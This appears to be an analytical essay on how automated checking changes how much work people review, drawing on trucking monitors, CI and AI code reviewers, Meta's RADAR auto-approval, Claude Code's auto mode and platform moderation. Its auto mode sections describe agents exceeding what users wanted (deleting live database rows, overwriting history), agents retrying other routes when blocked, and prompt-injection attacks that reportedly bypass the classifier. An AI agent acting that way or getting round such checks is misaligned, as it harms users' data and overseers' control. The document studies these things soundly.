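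The government surveys behind these figures sampled different trucks each time. Baker and Hubbard therefore grouped trucks by home state, cargo, trailer and distance, and compared each group's adoption of on-board computers with its change in ownership. Driver ownership fell most in the groups that adopted most, and the computers would account for slightly more than a quarter of the overall decline. A second estimate used only the differences in adoption that came from cargo type, since companies hauling petroleum or chemicals, for example, had other reasons to want the records. By that estimate, the computers accounted for about half of the decline, assuming cargo did not affect changes in ownership in any other way.

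This is fairly strong evidence that cheaper checking changes whom a company trusts with a job. The shift was largest on long hauls, where drivers had the most opportunity to speed and rest. Drivers also seem to have driven better, since trucks with on-board computers used less fuel per mile. The difference was greater for employees than for owners, who already had a reason to drive well. But the work moved from one kind of driver to another, so total freight may not have grown.

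Monitoring also seems to have broadened drivers' jobs. Some drivers also unload and sort goods, and they are hard to supervise because they can unload slowly and then speed to make up the time. Such work is more common in shippers' own fleets than among carriers for hire. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), Baker and Hubbard found that where trip recorder adoption was 20 percentage points higher, the share of trucks in shippers' own fleets rose by about 2 points more. Their estimates imply a shift of about 3 points for packaged food and mixed cargo, which drivers often handle, and practically none for raw materials and bulky goods, which drivers rarely handle. The surveys did not record drivers' duties, so the broader jobs are an inference from where the shift occurred.

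The planning features had the opposite effect. Moving 20% of trucks from trip recorders to the advanced system shifted about 3 percentage points of them toward for-hire carriers, which are better at finding loads for return trips. A study that combined the two devices could have found almost no effect on ownership because the opposing effects would have largely offset each other.

*Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (Hubbard, 2003) comes closest to measuring volume. Hubbard used 1997 data on 22,206 trucks to estimate how many miles a truck traveled with cargo while away from its base. Trucks with trip recorders covered about 2% more loaded miles than trucks with no device, but the data are consistent with anything from about 3% fewer to 8% more. Trucks with the advanced system covered about 13% more. There was no such relationship in 1992, which makes it less likely that adopters had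 always been better at finding loads.

Better planning therefore increased the work each truck did, while easier checking had no clear effect. But Hubbard's measure leaves out additional trips and trucks, so it would miss much of any rebound. A truck already on the road also has little room for more work, whereas a developer can start another AI agent in a minute. Recorders log the whole trip, but none of these studies measured how many of the logs anyone read, so they don't show what share of the work was checked.

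### Which decisions reach the manager

A tool that helps workers solve problems themselves leaves fewer decisions to their manager, while one that makes it easier to ask the manager leaves more. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with two jobs. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because they could not easily consult their governments, and they lost that power as communication improved. Nurses gained responsibility because better information lets them diagnose complaints that used to require a doctor.

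In their model, workers handle common problems and pass exceptions to a manager. If workers pass on a fraction q of their problems, and answering all of one worker's daily problems would take a fraction h of the manager's day, one manager can support 1/(hq) workers. If q is 20% and h is one half, that is ten workers. Better information might let workers solve more problems alone and pass on only 10%. The manager could then support twenty workers, but would decide half as large a share of their problems. If better communication halved h instead, each question would take less of the manager's time, so workers might pass on 40% of their problems. The manager would still support ten workers, but would decide twice as large a share of their problems.

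Data on manufacturers in the US and Europe fit the theory. Plant managers had more autonomy where their firms used software that gathers data on production, orders and finances in one system. Production workers had more autonomy where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both technologies were also associated with more workers per manager. Internal computer networks, which make it easier to consult someone, were associated with less autonomy.

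Because firms choose their own software, Bloom and colleagues looked for outside influences on adoption. For the data systems, they used a plant's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading vendor is based. For internal networks, they used differences in telecommunication costs between countries. Both methods strengthened the results. The results can be read as causal if distance and telecommunication costs affect management only through the technology, which is plausible but hard to prove.

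AI review tools can work in either way. A tool that explains a fault to the author lets the author fix it alone, so fewer questions reach a senior engineer, who can then supervise more people. A tool that condenses a long change into one clear question could lead the senior engineer to make a larger share of the decisions. Bloom and colleagues measured who had the authority to decide, not the amount of work or how much of it was checked, so their results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

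### Automated tests and review bots

Software teams automated part of their checking long before language models could review code. With continuous integration, a server builds the software with each proposed change and runs tests on it. In *Quality and Productivity Outcomes Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub* (2015), Vasilescu, Yu and colleagues compared activity in 246 projects before and after they adopted the same testing service, adjusting for other influences on productivity and quality.

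After adopting continuous integration, projects merged more pull requests from their core developers and rejected fewer from both core developers and outsiders. Developers reported more bugs, which Vasilescu and colleagues take as a sign that the tests helped developers find defects. Users did not report more bugs, so there was no visible loss of quality for them.

A rise in merged changes may not indicate a rebound, because a project can merge more changes by rejecting fewer. As with GitHub's AI reviewer, the projects that expected to grow may also have adopted automated testing early. Vasilescu and colleagues point out that faster acceptance might attract more contributors, which would be a rebound, but they measured only the overall effect and did not try to isolate this one.

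Another possible explanation is that projects change as they age, with or without automated tests. *Studying the impact of CI on pull request delivery time* added a comparison group of projects that never introduced continuous integration, and found that they did not get faster at delivering pull requests. Aging is therefore unlikely to explain gains in speed, but the growth in merged changes still needs a similar test.

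The studies of automated testing did not report the human-checked share, and the right denominator is not obvious. According to Vasilescu and colleagues, core developers on a typical project reject pull requests that fail their tests and review those that pass. Suppose 30 of every 100 pull requests fail and reviewers used to read all 100. If they now skip the failures, they can read 100 passing pull requests in the same hours, out of about 143 submitted. People would then read only 70% of the pull requests submitted, but still everything that the project merges. The human-checked share concerns work that takes effect, so it would stay at 100% while volume grew by 43%.

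*Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2020) studied open-source projects that adopted bots to post automated feedback on pull requests. After adoption, the projects merged more pull requests, and developers discussed them less.

Less discussion could mean that people read the changes less carefully, or that a bot answered routine questions so nobody had to ask them. Comment counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't show how many changes a person read. Projects also chose when to adopt a bot, as they did with automated tests, so something else that changed around the same time may explain part of the result. Still, more merging with less discussion is what we would expect if checking shifted from people to machines.

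### AI reviewers

When Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer, Code Review, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. More changes therefore got a substantive check of some kind, but people didn't necessarily check more of them. Code Review posts comments itself, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the comments came from people, who may have commented no more than before, or even less.

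A person still approves every pull request at Anthropic, so by that standard the human-checked share is 100% both before and after the tool arrived. But the company built the tool because people were skimming many pull requests instead of reading them closely. It gives no figures for how long people spent on each pull request or how the volume of code changed afterward.

Anthropic mostly reports what the tool finds. It flagged problems in 31% of pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines and in 84% of those with more than 1,000, where it found an average of 7.5 problems per pull request. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That suggests few false alarms, although a finding that nobody examined would also go unmarked, and the figure doesn't show how many faults the tool missed. In one case it flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a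 live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it. If such cases are common, the tool is most useful on the changes that people are most likely to approve without checking closely.

Copilot now accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, and more than 12,000 organizations run it automatically on every pull request. These figures measure adoption, not its effects. Copilot would account for one in five reviews whether it added 20 to the 80 that people already wrote or replaced 20 of the 100 they used to write. GitHub also says that one customer, WEX, ships about 30% more code, but WEX's developers use Copilot to write code too, so the increase can't be attributed to automated review.

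Jellyfish, an engineering analytics company, makes the boldest claim about volume. It gave 18 of its own engineers an AI reviewer called Bugbot in June 2025 and compared their work over the next 43 business days with the previous 43. The line totals in this table are Jellyfish's number of pull requests multiplied by their average size.

| Per developer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 11.4 | 23.9 |
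| Average lines per pull request | 1,481 | 268 |
| Total lines | about 16,900 | about 6,400 |
| Pull requests sent back for changes | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Bugs reported | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The number of pull requests more than doubled, but if the sizes are right, the engineers produced 62% less code. Jellyfish itself says that they split their code into smaller pieces rather than writing more of it. Smaller changes are easier to review, so this may well be an improvement, but it is not evidence that people took on more work.

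However, these sizes may be wrong. Jellyfish gives the same two averages, 1,481 and 268 lines, for a different comparison in early 2026 between these engineers and 54 colleagues who did not use Bugbot. Two separate comparisons would rarely produce identical averages. Without reliable sizes, we can't tell whether the volume of work rose or fell.

The cause of the doubling is uncertain too. Comparing engineers with themselves removes fixed differences between people, such as speed, but not the effects of other changes that summer, including better coding agents. Earlier figures for the 54 colleagues could have shown how much output was rising anyway, but Jellyfish reports their figures only for 2026. Bugbot users opened about twice as many pull requests as those colleagues that year. The engineers who chose to use Bugbot may already have been more productive.

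Jellyfish reports that the median pull request took 17.8 hours to complete for Bugbot users and 5.5 hours for the others. It suggests that more pull requests were waiting for the same human reviewers. If so, the AI reviewer had not replaced human review at Jellyfish, and human review still limited how quickly pull requests were completed. Jellyfish doesn't report what share of pull requests a person reviewed.

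The study by Xu and colleagues is still the best test of whether AI review increases volume. In it, pull requests per maintainer rose 10% and added lines per pull request fell 14%. If both figures apply to the same work, total added lines fell by about 5%. As at Jellyfish, AI review seems to lead people to submit work in smaller pieces, with no clear increase in the total. Coding agents had a larger effect at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, where pull requests became more numerous and slightly longer.

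### Faster reviews without an easier workload

If AI reviewers save time and the volume of work does not grow, the people who use them should find it easier to keep up. Newman and colleagues found no sign of this in their survey. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI for review. Among those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had worsened it, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% said it had slowed them down.

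Newman and colleagues then tested whether people who used AI for review, or who saw more AI comments on the changes they reviewed, had less difficulty with the volume of work. None of the four measures of use and exposure was associated with less difficulty, and people who had used AI for review reported slightly more.

A rebound could explain the slightly greater difficulty among users. If reviews get faster and colleagues respond by submitting more, the queue stays as long as it was. But Newman and colleagues favor another explanation, that overloaded reviewers may be the ones who turn to AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing that code review could fill an eight-hour day. AI review may also save some time, but much less than coding agents add to the queue.

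Comparing colleagues is also a poor way to detect a rebound. If a team submits more because review has become easier, the extra work reaches every reviewer, including those who don't use AI. Users and non-users would then report similar difficulty even if the rebound were large. Few respondents could serve as an unexposed comparison group, since 93% had seen an AI bot comment on changes they reviewed. Comparing whole teams would avoid this problem.

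AI review may also save less time than people think, because somebody has to check the AI's comments. Among developers who answered questions about AI review, 89% said they checked whether its comments were valid or relevant. More than half said it failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 28% said its feedback was often difficult or slow to verify.

The survey did not measure the share of work that people checked. The closest question was how often a pull request that the respondent wanted to review was merged without their review. This happened at least half the time for 15% of respondents. 19% said it happened more often than before AI coding tools and 14% said less often, a difference too small to show a clear trend. Someone else may have reviewed those changes, so even a clear rise would not have proved that people were checking a smaller share.

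## What changes when software approves work without a person?

When software approves work without a person, people check a smaller share of it by design. The effect on how many errors get through depends on how carefully people were checking before and on which work the software handles. Meta lets software approve some code changes, but its published figures don't show whether people would have caught more of the faults in them. A test using planted dangers suggests that software stops far more of a coding agent's dangerous commands than people do.

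### How Meta picks changes that nobody has to read

At Meta, the volume of code grew before software began approving changes without a person. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and attributes over 80% of that rise to AI agents. The average change merged by a person also grew by 105.9% in lines of code. If both figures describe the same work, each developer produced about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of reviews waiting.

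Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which can approve and land a code change without waiting for a person. To qualify, most changes must pass an eligibility check, a risk score, an AI reviewer and automated tests.

RADAR leaves changes to open-source code and code covered by financial reporting law to people. Eligibility also depends on who or what wrote the change. A human author needs a suitable role and a team that is on call to fix problems. Meta's AI agent for routine edits, RACER, works from runbooks, which are standing instructions for one type of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely reverted or rejected them. Each runbook also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes.

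The risk score estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident and ranks it against other changes. By default, a human-written change must be among the safest 5%. The usual limit is the safest 20% for AI agents and the safest 50% for trusted runbooks.

The AI reviewer then reads the code. It looks for safe kinds of edit, such as formatting or added tests, and for warning signs, such as a logic error or a security hole. It approves a change only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If it finds even one warning sign, it sends the change to a person. An agent's approved change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

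Organizations within Meta can adjust these rules. One effectively skips the risk score for changes written by bots and relies on the AI reviewer. Scripts that make a fixed, fully specified edit in many places skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer, because a person has already approved the script. Nobody reads the individual edits, which lowers the share of changes that a person checks, but reviewing a predictable script carefully once may be more useful than glancing at hundreds of the resulting edits. Meta doesn't extend this exemption to AI-written edits, since they can differ each time.

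RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or about 62%. Meta doesn't report how many changes its developers made in total, so we don't know what share RADAR handled or what share people checked. People reviewed some of the human-written changes after RADAR landed them, and someone may have looked at an agent's change during the waiting period.

Once nobody has to read each change, the daily caps limit volume. At the time of the study, all of RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week, and a single runbook at the highest cap could submit more than that in two days. Meta set the caps to stop agents from flooding the system, so it evidently considers a large increase possible, but it doesn't report whether RADAR has caused one.

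### Low-risk changes cause few incidents anyway

Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR selects changes that would rarely cause trouble whoever reviewed them, such as deleting unused code or reformatting a file, so these lower rates don't show that software reviews code much better than people do.

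Older data from Meta suggest how much difference selection makes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version of the risk score on past changes. The half scored as riskiest contained 84.6% of the changes that later caused severe incidents. The safest half contained the other 15.4%, so incidents were about 5.5 times rarer there. People had already reviewed all these changes as part of Meta's normal process, so the gap came from the changes themselves. A similar gap could therefore appear even if software approved the whole safest half without reading any of the code.

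The version of the risk score that Abreu and colleagues describe as in use caught 27.9% of incident-causing changes when it flagged the riskiest tenth of all changes. The RADAR paper gives 60% as an example of what the score catches at that level, so it has probably improved since.

A gap of 5.5 times is much smaller than a gap of 50, but many of RADAR's changes had to meet a stricter limit than the safest half did, and its other filters also favor harmless edits. Turning away risky changes also makes the work RADAR lands less dangerous, and those changes may end up in the comparison group. The AI reviewer may have caught real faults as well, but these ratios don't show how much of the gap comes from that and how much comes from RADAR handling safer changes.

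Meta also calculates both rates over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't land. If few of those could have added a revert or an incident to the count, the rates among landed changes would be up to 1.6 times higher. Even at 1.6 times, the incident rate would still be only about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes.

Meta's experts examined the incidents by hand and, according to a footnote, deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". This presumably means a person would have missed those faults too, in which case dropping the human review caused no additional incidents. But the experts were judging with hindsight and didn't examine smaller faults, and Meta doesn't say how many incidents there were.

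Meta also loosened one of RADAR's risk limits, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterwards RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* concludes that the looser limit let more changes through without making the system less safe. It gives no earlier approval rate, so the size of the gain is unknown. The revert and incident ratios combine all 535,290 changes from both periods, so they could hide a rise in incidents among the newly admitted changes. The paper acknowledges that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that other rules may have changed at the same time.

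A better test would be to have people first review a random 1% of the changes that RADAR is ready to land. Based on the numbers so far, that would be about 3,300 reviews. If the reviewers found almost nothing, Meta would have good evidence that reviewers' time is better spent elsewhere.

Using the score to approve changes also makes its mistakes more serious. Meta originally used it to hold back risky changes at times such as weekends and Black Friday, when few engineers were available to fix problems. A risky change that the score missed still went through the usual human review. Under RADAR, such a change may be approved without anyone reading it.

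A limit based on ranking also doesn't stop the number of errors from growing with volume. Suppose Meta keeps the ranking up to date and developers go from 10,000 changes a day to 30,000. The safest half, which can skip human review, then grows from 5,000 changes to 15,000. If the changes are otherwise similar, about three times as many faults get through.

People also learn a codebase by reviewing it. The RADAR paper judges that little of this learning has been lost so far, because the changes RADAR handles are unlike those people usually review, but warns that more could be lost as RADAR's coverage grows. Woodruff points out that reviewers need to know the code, so people who review less now may be less able to review later.

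### The prompts that users approved

Auto mode, in which a classifier approves Claude Code's commands, replaced a human check that many users had already abandoned. Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering account, and 97% according to its August announcement. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if only 3% were objectionable.

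Claude Code can present a plan before it starts a task, and Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of these plans. People still use their judgment when the agent asks less often and about something larger, which makes it more likely that they approve permission prompts out of inattention. They do have more reason to disagree with a plan, since it concerns what they want done and a task has many possible approaches. But a plan also comes up only once, before the work begins, while permission prompts interrupt people dozens or hundreds of times a day.

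Many users had found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting certain commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. These people had stopped checking because it was tedious, whether or not software could check for them. For them, auto mode adds a check instead of replacing one, and it ignores their broadest rules while it is on.

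Auto mode first applies the user's remaining rules, and it normally lets the agent read files and edit the project without further review. The classifier evaluates most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions.

The classifier first runs a fast filter that blocks anything doubtful, then a slower step that reasons about whatever the filter blocked. In Anthropic's tests in March, adding the slower step cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. Asking an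 agent to clean up a pull request, for example, doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

RADAR sends a change to a person when its assessment is uncertain. When auto mode blocks a command, the agent usually tries another way to do the task, and permission prompts return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People therefore see few of the difficult cases with auto mode. They still have some control over the finished work because, according to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier by default blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved.

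### What the planted commands reveal

Anthropic reports how often its classifier, which blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, disagreed with the paid testers, who refused 13.6%. That is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

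Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. They were therefore least useful where a second check was most needed, probably because some commands look safer than others to both people and software. If people read code the way they read one prompt after another, the developer with forty changes a day probably finds the AI reviewer's misses harder to spot than other faults, contrary to the earlier assumption.

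People also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, about 17% of the time early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been hastier from the start. Still, research on automation complacency would lead us to expect a decline. The classifier's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

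The testers had no work of their own at risk, so they probably caught fewer dangerous commands than people would in their own work. A developer whose computer can reach a customer database might read more carefully. But to match the classifier, she would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and keep doing so after dozens of harmless prompts.

Some people may carefully review every action, and Anthropic says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them. The classifier missed 17% of the real cases in March, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The study supports replacing the checks most people actually do, which are much weaker than those a careful person could do.

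### Evidence from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session caused and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

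These sessions involved people's own work, which removes the main weakness of the experiment with paid testers. But users chose which mode to use, and the percentages apply only to sessions that the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. On the other hand, auto mode lets the agent work longer, so a typical auto mode session may contain more actions that could go wrong.

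Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file that it reads. None of the company's 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average. The result is therefore encouraging about the models but weak evidence of how much the classifier adds.

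Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave the classifier a harder test by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the figures don't show how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has argued since auto mode's launch in March that agents should run in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections they can reach. A sandbox applies fixed rules rather than relying on a classifier's judgment, which could be wrong. After Anthropic published its results in August, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly. But he pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about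 prompt injection. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that he says gets past auto mode 80% of the time (Willison, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, 2026).

The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs tested a fixed set of attacks it had developed against an older Claude model, whereas Rehberger looked for a weakness in auto mode itself. An attacker who finds such a weakness can use it repeatedly, so the average catch rate on a fixed test gives limited reassurance. The case for the sandbox Willison prefers is strongest here, because it limits the damage even when every check fails. But a sandbox takes more setup and can't prevent harm through files or services the agent needs for its task. Claude Code lets people use both auto mode and a sandbox.

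### Does auto mode lead to more delegation?

Business customers who use auto mode produce 25% more pull requests, which is consistent with a rebound but could also be explained by self-selection. Better evidence could come from comparing similar accounts shortly before and after the default changed, which began on several plans on 14 August 2026. This would remove much of the self-selection, although new models released around the same time could still affect the result.

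If auto mode caused the entire 25% increase in pull requests, it would also create more review work for people, because auto mode doesn't review pull requests. With the same review hours and the same time per review, people could review only 80% as large a share of pull requests as before.

The time people save on prompts could make up for some of this. Suppose the developer used to answer 200 prompts a day at five seconds each. Auto mode saves her about 17 minutes, and if she adds all of it to her 100 minutes of review, she can read 17% more changes. With 25% more changes arriving, the share she reads falls by about 7% instead of 20%. The time would probably also be better spent on review, since she was catching little by approving prompts. But she doesn't have to spend it on review, and could start another agent instead.

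### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stopping it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users did more of this as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

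Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step and experienced users let the agent work and step in when needed. That is plausible, because someone who has just approved every command has little reason to interrupt. A low interruption rate among beginners therefore doesn't mean they are paying less attention.

But an interruption isn't always a check. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and some happened because users already had what they needed. If these proportions are the same at every level of experience, interruptions to correct or inform the agent rose with experience from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction even if nobody watched more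 closely.

The most experienced users are also unusual. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked working this way had probably stopped long before reaching 750. Part of the apparent effect of experience may therefore come from differences between heavy users and everyone else.

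These users check less, as measured by the human-checked share, because they usually interrupt the agent after some actions have already taken effect. How much that matters depends on whether someone can undo those actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Stopping the agent a minute late may be good enough for the rest. But that 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions, and watching the agent is a poor substitute for approving them beforehand.

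Watching an agent also gets harder as its work gets longer. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. With agents built by customers, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic considers these figures upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

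The agent can reduce the need for people to watch it by asking when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic calls these stops an important kind of oversight. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode now encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The new default may therefore weaken this protection while the classifier strengthens another.

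The study doesn't establish whether monitoring works as well as approval, because it counts interruptions but not how many mistakes people caught or missed. A researcher could use planted errors here too, by having an agent make a harmless but visible mistake partway through a task and recording how many users stop it. Anthropic's own engineers intervened less often over time, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions can therefore rise or fall because the agent needs more or less correction.

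The study also took place before auto mode existed. Its experienced users had usually seen many commands before they stopped approving each one, and may have learned from them what tends to go wrong. New users now start in auto mode and skip that stage. They have a classifier that the earlier users didn't have, but less practice at noticing when to step in.

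## What does content moderation show about automated and human checking?

On large social media platforms, software makes most decisions to remove posts, and people check few of those decisions before they take effect. TikTok and Meta have also cut their number of human moderators. This doesn't demonstrate a rebound, because users decide how much they post. But platforms have to publish some of their results, so there is a public record of what happens when machines check in place of people.

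### How a platform checks billions of posts

TikTok removed 204.5 million videos worldwide between July and September 2025, about 0.7% of everything uploaded, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. Users therefore uploaded roughly 29 billion items in three months. Looking at each one for ten seconds would take about 160,000 people working full time.

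Platforms therefore begin with software that scans what users upload. The software can remove a suspicious post or queue it for a human reviewer. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that each quarter its reviewers normally clear millions of videos that software had flagged. Users can also report posts and appeal when their own are removed.

In 2023 Facebook was telling some users that it had too many reports to review theirs, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). When software takes over a queue like that, it checks some reports that a person would have reviewed and some that nobody would have. According to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025), Meta also uses language models to clear its review queues of posts that the models confidently classify as acceptable, which leaves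 reviewers more time for the rest.

Moderators can miss a post that breaks the rules, or remove one that doesn't. Missed posts are like escaped errors in software, and wrong removals are false alarms. Platforms publish much more about false alarms, probably because users complain when their posts are wrongly removed.

### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

In spring 2020 the pandemic left YouTube with far fewer reviewers, so it let software remove more videos without human review and accepted that more of those removals would be wrong. Limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. The removal figures below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the numbers of appeals and reinstated videos from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In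 A Single Quarter*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Known mistakes doubled as a share of removals and quadrupled in number. The true number was higher, since most people don't appeal. In the extreme case that YouTube was wrong about the other removed videos as often as about the appealed ones, wrong removals would have risen from 1.4 million to about 5.7 million. Removals of videos that did break the rules would still have risen by about 36%, from 4.2 million to about 5.7 million. The real trade-off was probably better, because people have more reason to appeal when their video was harmless.

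These figures don't compare software with people on the same task. YouTube had fewer reviewers, but it also set its software to remove videos more readily. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals of suspected violations in those categories more than tripled. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* also records that in June 2020 the company stopped counting appeals against actions other than video removals, so the doubling is reliable only if both quarters use the new count.

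To limit the harm to people who post videos, YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed, and it assigned extra staff to appeals. That autumn it began to shift work back to human reviewers, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). According to the same article, the faster removals had a benefit, as 44% of the removed videos came down before anyone had watched them.

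Platforms still reverse many decisions on appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions, and the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in two years. Platforms reversed 30% of those, a rate between YouTube's for the two quarters of 2020. TikTok reinstated almost 9 million videos worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, or 4.4% of the number it removed. That is three times YouTube's share in the spring of 2020, though TikTok may also restore videos that nobody appealed.

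### What TikTok and Meta report now

TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, and software removed 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). People therefore took part in about 6 million removals. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, 64 more than in its previous report but 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024.

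TikTok's reported removals rose about fourfold between the first and second halves of 2025, but a change in counting may explain most of the increase. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives 27.8 million removals for the first half, and the figure for the second half was about 112 million. The second-half figure included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

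TikTok's accuracy figures are just as hard to compare. It reported 99.2% accuracy for its moderation systems in the first half of 2025, and for the second half it reported that 97.6% of automated decisions had proved correct. Accuracy may have fallen, or automated decisions about comments may be less accurate than other decisions. If the 97.6% applies to all of TikTok's automated removals in the second half, about 2.5 million were wrong.

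Meta reports moderation errors both as a share of its enforcement actions and as a share of all content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in late 2025. Both figures can be true, because if a platform acts on 1% of posts and 9% of those actions are wrong, it has wrongly acted on 0.09% of all posts. Meta's users produce hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, so at that rate there would be 180 million mistakes for every 200 billion posts.

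The available error figures are shares of five different things:

| Figure | What it is a share of | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, correct actions, mid-2026 | All enforcement actions | 91% to 92% |
| Meta, wrong removals, late 2025 | All content | Under 0.1% |
| TikTok in the EU, correct automated decisions, late 2025 | All automated decisions | 97.6% |
| TikTok worldwide, reinstated videos, third quarter of 2025 | Removed videos | 4.4% |
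| YouTube, reinstated videos, spring 2020 | Appeals | 50% |
| All platforms in the EU, reversed decisions, two years | Appeals | 30% |

Platforms also define "automated" differently. YouTube has counted a removal as automated if software flagged the video first, even if a person made the decision to remove it. TikTok's 94.1% covers only removals without human review. Comparing the two figures directly would understate how much YouTube's reviewers do.

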